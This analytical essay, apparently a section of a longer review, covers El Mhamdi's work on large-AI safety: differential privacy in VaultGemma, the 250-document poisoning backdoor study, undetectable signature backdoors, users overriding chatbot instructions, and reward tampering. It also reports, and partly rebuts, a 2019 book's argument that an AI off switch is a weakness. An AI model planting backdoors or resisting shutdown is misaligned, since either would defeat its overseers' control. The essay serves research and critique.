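Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as the non-private models of roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe than the privately trained VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them. The largest relative loss was in general knowledge, as the memorisation premise implies. But each generation of non-private Gemma models has reproduced less of its training text than the last, so better models do not always copy more. Private training requires much larger batches of data and more computation, according to Google Research's announcement of VaultGemma.

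VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so it does not refute the 2022 argument. The 2022 paper had already criticised guarantees of this kind and called for ε to be much smaller than 1 for each user. If a user repeats a secret in five places, the simplest calculation multiplies ε by five. At VaultGemma's level, this raises the limit on how much the secret can change any probability from a factor of about 7 to about 22,000. More careful calculations give better guarantees, but these also weaken quickly as repetitions increase.

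Guaranteeing privacy for each sequence rather than each person also makes the privacy bound easier to satisfy. Google's dataset of 13 trillion tokens divides into about 13 billion sequences, more than ten times the number of parameters in VaultGemma. The model therefore meets even the demanding condition that *N* exceed *d*. A model with a trillion parameters and a guarantee for each person could not meet it, because there are fewer than a trillion people.

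Developers who train on web pages may be unable to guarantee each person's privacy. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes differential privacy as the only robust protection against memorisation, but notes that protecting individuals requires knowing whose data is whose. It calls this "fundamentally impossible" for data collected from the open web.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

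The strongest later evidence on poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish only after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

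This supports the authors' warning about poisoning, but the result does not follow from their theorem. The bound depends on the share of attackers. If 0.00016% of users were attackers, the bound would rule out only errors smaller than about two millionths of Δ, and that figure would fall further as the clean data grew. The backdoor worked equally well because it changes the model's behaviour on very few inputs, so a method could estimate the average gradient almost perfectly and still let the backdoor through.

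The experiments covered only simple backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether these would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

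### The case against current fixes

The 2022 paper dismisses the usual remedies as "alchemical", a reference to a talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it worked without anyone understanding why. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of what people will ask, since 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. The paper cites a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so a tester who tried only the first phrase would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

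El Mhamdi and his co-authors accept that fine-tuning on reliable data appears to reduce harm, but say it offers little guarantee. If developers add differential privacy only at this stage, the model can still reveal what it memorised earlier, a point VaultGemma's developers also make. Pre-prompting means giving a chatbot written instructions before the user's first message. Users had bypassed such instructions by asking the chatbot to disregard them, and in a long enough conversation the model could stop following them.

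The authors were more hopeful about alignment, by which they mean teaching a model which outputs people want. A model that could recognise sensitive text might remove it from the training data. But they saw no reliable way to align a model, and no large, secure collection of human judgements for it to learn from.

These criticisms show only that the fixes come without guarantees. A measure that stops most attacks is worth having even if nobody can prove it stops them all. El Mhamdi has since taken a similar position. In a 2024 study of poisoned pictures, Bouaziz and colleagues wrote that a perfect defence might be impossible, but that developers still need to combine several imperfect ones, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up.

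### Proposed research and data marking

Besides calling for a moratorium on large-scale deployment, El Mhamdi and his co-authors proposed three lines of research in their 2022 paper. The first is a stronger form of privacy, correlated differential privacy, which would also protect information about a person that appears in other people's data. Parents discuss their children in emails, for example, and American police identified the Golden State Killer from DNA evidence although they had no record of his own DNA. The second is a way to certify who supplies data, ideally by giving every person a single verifiable digital identity. This would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would not stop real people from posting falsehoods. The third is building large, secure public datasets of human judgements about how influential AI systems should behave.

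El Mhamdi has also worked on using poisoning to protect data by marking it. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) presents a method for image datasets. The owner creates secret keys, each pairing an image of random noise with a random label, and slightly alters about 0.1% of the images in the dataset. A model trained on the altered dataset tends to give the noise images their secret labels, without becoming less accurate on ordinary images.

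The owner needs to see only the model's top guesses and can calculate the risk of a false accusation. With 1,000 possible labels, an innocent model has a 1% chance of including the right label among its ten best guesses for any one key. Its chance of doing so for at least five of ten keys is about one in 40 million.

The group extended the idea to sound in *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) and to the text used to train language models in *Winter Soldier* (2025). In the text version, the model learns a secret response that appears nowhere in the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that this also means defenders cannot rule out a backdoor just by filtering the data.

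## "Le fabuleux chantier" and the critique of large technology companies

In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), El Mhamdi and the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang told general readers that nobody could slow AI down much, and that people who worried about it should work on making it beneficial. They even saw some advantages in monopolies. El Mhamdi departed from this position in 2022, when he and his co-authors called for a halt to the deployment of large AI models. Google had refused him permission in January of that year to publish the work containing this call.

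### Three theses and YouTube

Shortly before the book came out, El Mhamdi and Hoang summarised it chapter by chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. They defend three theses: that making AI beneficial is urgent, that it is a huge challenge, and that people with all sorts of talents should therefore get the best conditions for helping. The book is meant to serve the third thesis, and they had lawyers, psychologists, investors and managers in mind as well as programmers.

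El Mhamdi and Hoang based their case for urgency on AI that people were already using. They thought the most powerful AIs of 2019 were probably the recommender systems of Facebook and YouTube. By their figures for that year, people watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, an average of half an hour for each of its two billion users, and 70% of views came from the site's recommendations. They argued that such systems were already killing people as a side effect of maximising attention, and cited the spread of anti-vaccination videos and of hatred against minorities in Myanmar.

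The 70% figure measures how often people accept a recommendation, not how much recommendations change what they watch. Someone who clicks on a suggested football video might have searched for one anyway. A later estimate in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* has a similar weakness. The paper argues that if 1% of YouTube's recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, then tens of millions a day are potentially life-endangering, but that count includes recommendations of accurate videos on those subjects.

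El Mhamdi and Hoang also put the chance of human-level AI by 2025 at 1% or more, which they considered enough to justify extreme worry. But they deliberately did not base the first thesis on this estimate, because they wanted to persuade readers who thought human-level AI was a fantasy.

### What a recommender should aim for

El Mhamdi and Hoang use reinforcement learning to explain why the task is hard. A recommender rewarded for watch time will favour whatever keeps people watching, including outrage. Changing the reward may only create a similar problem, since an AI can exploit any gap between what the reward measures and the goal behind it. They concluded that aligning an AI's objective with human values was almost sufficient to make it "robustly beneficial", their term for AI that does good even under attack, error and uncertainty about values.

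Their roadmap begins with reliable data, because an AI with a good objective can still do harm if it acts on false or poisoned information. They also want AIs to track their own uncertainty.

Someone then has to choose the objective. People may never agree on values, so the authors turned to voting, which at least gives an answer in a limited time. Their main example was the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked volunteers whose lives a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The volunteers were not representative of humanity, and no electorate could vote on each of the millions of choices a recommender system makes every day. One remedy the authors discussed is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's values from their behavior.

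Behaviour and votes both reflect moral judgments that are biased and inconsistent, so El Mhamdi and Hoang did not want an AI to follow the preferences people declare. They favoured the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. On this view, if a viewer wants one more video at two in the morning but also wishes to be someone who goes to bed, the recommender should serve the second desire.

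This part of the plan is the most open to abuse. Unlike a vote, which anyone can recount, what people would want under better conditions cannot be observed, so a company could pass off its own wishes as theirs. The authors acknowledged that telling preferences from volitions is difficult and that few people were studying how to do it.

Tournesol, a non-profit project that both men have worked on, is a practical attempt at part of the roadmap. Volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which ones deserve a wider audience. The project aims to build a large, secure database of these judgments, which could guide recommender systems in place of clicks. A considered comparison is probably closer to volition than a click, and comparisons can help what the authors call "mute news", important subjects that get little attention because few people share them. But Tournesol's volunteers select themselves,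 as the Moral Machine's did, and fake accounts could poison its data too.

Even a well-chosen objective fails if the AI can tamper with the mechanism that measures its success. El Mhamdi and Hoang compared this to people taking drugs, which produce the feeling of reward without the achievement. They proposed designing rewards that would give an AI a reason to protect and even improve the mechanism, and called this perhaps the most critical and most neglected problem. Their proposal may be circular, because rewarding an AI for keeping its measurements accurate requires another measurement of their accuracy, which the AI could also tamper with.

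The last part of the roadmap is decentralisation. EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019) lists it, along with distribution, among the book's key recommendations. At the time, the main reason was reliability, since an AI that ran on one machine would stop whenever the machine crashed. YouTube's recommender already ran on many machines, and the authors expected future AIs to do the same, which would expose them to Byzantine participants too. Spreading the work over a company's own computers still leaves the company in charge, though, and El Mhamdi's later demands went further.

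The roadmap reflects a complaint El Mhamdi made to EPFL, that computer scientists leave such dilemmas to ethicists, who send them back as computer science questions. The book proposes "computational moral philosophy" in response, which means testing moral theories against data and checking whether a computer could apply them in the time available. A recommender must choose the next video in a fraction of a second, so it cannot use a moral rule that takes a year to compute.

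### The off switch as a weakness

El Mhamdi had co-written a paper on agents that do not learn to avoid interruption, but in the book he and Hoang doubted that an off switch would help much. They pointed out that anyone who wanted to stop YouTube's recommender would probably have to convince a large part of YouTube's board. A switch could even make an AI less safe, because a "tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer" or a hacker might press it. Security engineers often treat a hidden way into a system as a flaw to remove. El Mhamdi and Hoang saw an off switch the same way and argued that AIs should be safe despite humans.

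This is a good argument against a switch that one person can press. A company could require several people to agree before it shuts a system down, which would protect against the drunk engineer but slow the response in an emergency. Having no switch is safe only if the AI's objective is right, and the book devotes several chapters to how hard that is to achieve.

### The dispute over "AI kills"

The authors first planned to call the book "AI kills – The fabulous enterprise to make it robustly beneficial". They admitted that "AI kills" was clickbait, but hoped it would reach a wide audience and turn attention from Terminator-style robots to AI's side effects. They thought they could justify the title to a calm person in three minutes.

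Several forum readers disagreed. One expected a sensational title to make the debate more confused and political, and thought AI safety needed academic researchers more than it needed another hot topic in corporations. Another objected that "AI kills" treats an AI as a person, when it is only a function that makes predictions from its inputs. This reader added that the summary did not mention the good AI had done. El Mhamdi and Hoang dropped the phrase "AI kills" before publication. They answered the criticism about missing benefits by saying that they had tried not to upset readers with a negative view of AI, and that their fifth chapter dwelt on its opportunities.

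### Races and monopolies

In that chapter, the authors argue that nobody could slow AI progress much, because it is driven by money, politics, and moral reasons, since AI could improve healthcare and energy. They found the case that fighting AI progress is morally wrong compelling, but thought the opposing case was equally compelling for anyone worried about powerful AI.

They also considered a race between developers inevitable, and concluded that safety requirements must not be too demanding, because a developer that accepted such requirements would fall behind one that ignored them. They therefore distinguished making a beneficial AI, which a careful laboratory might manage, from making AIs beneficial, which means changing the systems that billions of people already use and whose owners have competitors. One forum reader warned that telling the public a race was inevitable might speed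 it up.

El Mhamdi and Hoang presented monopolies as a way to calm the race, because a company with no close rival can plan for the long term and delay a product for safety's sake. They urged companies such as Google and Facebook to organise the discussion of AI ethics themselves, by sharing their dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code.

Google's later conduct partly bears them out. An April 2023 New York Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, describes how Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's top lawyer told executives to fast-track AI projects. In March 2023, two of the company's reviewers recommended blocking its new chatbot, Bard, but Google released it that month, calling it a limited experiment. At Microsoft,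 an executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

### The dispute with Google

El Mhamdi worked part-time at Google while holding his university post. According to Communications Today, the company refused in January 2022 to let him publish the impossibility paper. Its reviewers asked for substantial changes, which he would not make. He released the paper through École Polytechnique that September instead. An executive presentation at Google later included a warning about similar privacy violations. He resigned in early 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons. He said that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits and called this "premature deployment."

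The paper mentions the affair only in a footnote to the 2023 version, which attributes a long delay to "Google's approval system" and the second affiliation of one unnamed author. The paper does contain some overstatements, but the article does not describe the changes Google wanted, so an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers were correcting these or suppressing a warning. A Google spokesman said in the same article that the company continued to make responsible AI "a top priority", but this statement does not address El Mhamdi's case.

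Google had been in a similar dispute in 2020, when it blocked a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics. The timing of both refusals weakens the book's case for monopolies. Google turned down El Mhamdi's paper ten months before ChatGPT's release, when the company was under less pressure and was still holding back its own chatbot. A lack of close rivals may make a company more careful with its products, but it did not make Google more willing to publish criticism of them.

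### From the book to a moratorium

The call for a moratorium also came before ChatGPT, so El Mhamdi and his co-authors were not reacting to the chatbot boom. They revised their demands in May 2023.

| | Book, 2019 | Paper, September 2022 | Paper, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | El Mhamdi and Hoang | Seven, including both | The same seven and Sébastien Rouault |
| Slowing AI | Not possible to any great extent | Moratorium on large-scale development, deployment and commercialisation | Moratorium on large-scale deployment and commercialisation |
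| Regulation | Only requirements that developers can bear in a race | Testing and auditing before large-scale deployment, as for drugs | A presumption that models break the law until an agency certifies them |
| Researchers | All kinds of talent should join in | Put security before performance | The same, and look into who funds research |

In 2022, El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted to slow the race for ever larger models, something the book had treated as close to hopeless. The 2023 version of their paper no longer includes "development" in the moratorium, so a company could comply and still train large AI models in its laboratories. They also wanted much more research on security. In practice, development and sale are hard to separate, because companies fund research with revenue from products, and a long ban on selling large AI models would leave less money for training them.

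The shift partly reflects the views of El Mhamdi's co-authors on the paper, most of whom had no part in the book. But his remarks to the New York Times show that he personally considered deployment premature. Much of his programme stayed the same. Recommender systems remained a central worry, and the paper repeats the book's calls for better data on human values and for decentralised AI.

The authors address the moratorium to public and private developers, and say that people should at the very least frown on the wide use of these models. They do not explain how a halt would hold if some developers ignored it. The book itself raises this objection, and the events of 2023 strengthened it. Google had held a chatbot back for more than two years, but stopped doing so within months of a competitor's success. A moratorium that regulators enforced on everyone would avoid the problem within one country,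 but not between countries. The authors answer this in part by saying that the Chinese government seemed to care more about controlling such systems than about deploying them quickly.

### Who should have to prove what

The authors pair the moratorium with what they call a presumption of non-compliance. Regulators would assume that every large AI model breaks the law, for example on data protection or discrimination, even when nobody has evidence that it does. To sell a model, its developer would need certification from a powerful, well-funded and independent agency. The authors compare this with the regulation of aircraft, medicines and food. They argue that the presumption is needed because the companies hold the data and the expertise, so a charity or a journalist who suspects a violation usually can't prove it.

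European law contains milder versions of this idea. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to be able to show that they follow its principles, and the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law requires a developer to get a certificate before releasing such a model.

The demand for certification is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. If no large AI model can be both accurate and secure, an agency that required strong security would have to ban every accurate model permanently. If it accepted weaker security, someone would have to decide how much leakage and manipulation society should tolerate, which cannot be derived from the theorems. Aircraft regulators face the same kind of choice, since no aircraft is perfectly safe, but they have decades of accident records to guide them.

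Certification could also favour the companies the authors criticise. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* itself cites a warning that large companies could use demands for differential privacy to shut out smaller ones that lack the staff to comply. A long approval process would probably have the same effect.

### Backdoors that outsiders cannot find

The technical argument against concentration comes from cryptography. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it that outsiders cannot detect by testing.

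Their construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a computer can easily check. Suppose a company trains a model to block violent videos. The company adds a hidden step that checks the fine detail of each video for a valid signature and lets the video through if it finds one. Ordinary videos practically never contain a valid signature, so the model passes every test. The holder of the key can imperceptibly alter a banned video so that it carries a signature and the model accepts it. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the key would need an exponential number of attempts to find such a video.

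For models in general, the proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and look at the results. Someone who could read the model's code might notice the extra step. Goldwasser and her colleagues also built backdoors that even a full inspection would not detect, but only for certain simple kinds of model.

The theorem shows what a company could do, but El Mhamdi and his co-authors offer no evidence that any company has done it. They worry because large technology companies have accommodated authoritarian governments, become more secretive about their models and dismissed ethics teams. In the 2022 version, they conceded that secrecy was reason enough for concern even without undetectable backdoors.

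The result also means that a certification agency could never rule out a backdoor of this kind by testing only the finished model, so it would have to oversee the training too. The authors go further and want training to be fully decentralised and verifiable, with many participants and no single one controlling the outcome. They point to methods that they and their colleagues had designed for this purpose.

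Decentralisation would stop one company from secretly rewriting a model, but it makes other attacks easier. Krum, for example, would no longer have the trusted server it depends on, and a more varied set of participants would increase heterogeneity, which helps attackers. Attackers can still plant a backdoor through poisoned documents, without controlling the training. A central developer can also withdraw or repair a faulty model, which nobody can do once thousands of participants hold copies.

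Verification might be possible without decentralisation. A company could let inspectors watch the training, or publish enough records for others to check each step. That would leave the company in control but make secret changes harder, and it might be easier than persuading companies to give up control.

### Who pays for the research

In the 2023 version, the authors call on scientists and journalists to look more closely at conflicts of interest, which they consider alarmingly large in AI and larger still in AI ethics. They cite a Reuters report that Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone", and compare this with how the tobacco, sugar and oil industries funded friendly scholars and disparaged those who exposed dangers. They ask universities and grant committees to favour work on security, and want calls for bans to become as normal in computer science papers as they are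 in research on tobacco.

The same scrutiny applies to the authors. Three of the eight, including El Mhamdi, listed an affiliation with Calicarpa, a cybersecurity start-up, and compulsory certification would probably create business for security companies. A financial interest does not by itself make either their theorems or the results of Google's researchers wrong.

Companies have also published findings that support El Mhamdi's warnings. Anthropic employees took part in the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, and Google reported VaultGemma's loss of accuracy. But the public can't tell from published papers how many others a company held back. El Mhamdi could release his because he also worked for a university. Researchers whose only employer is the company they want to criticise don't have that option.
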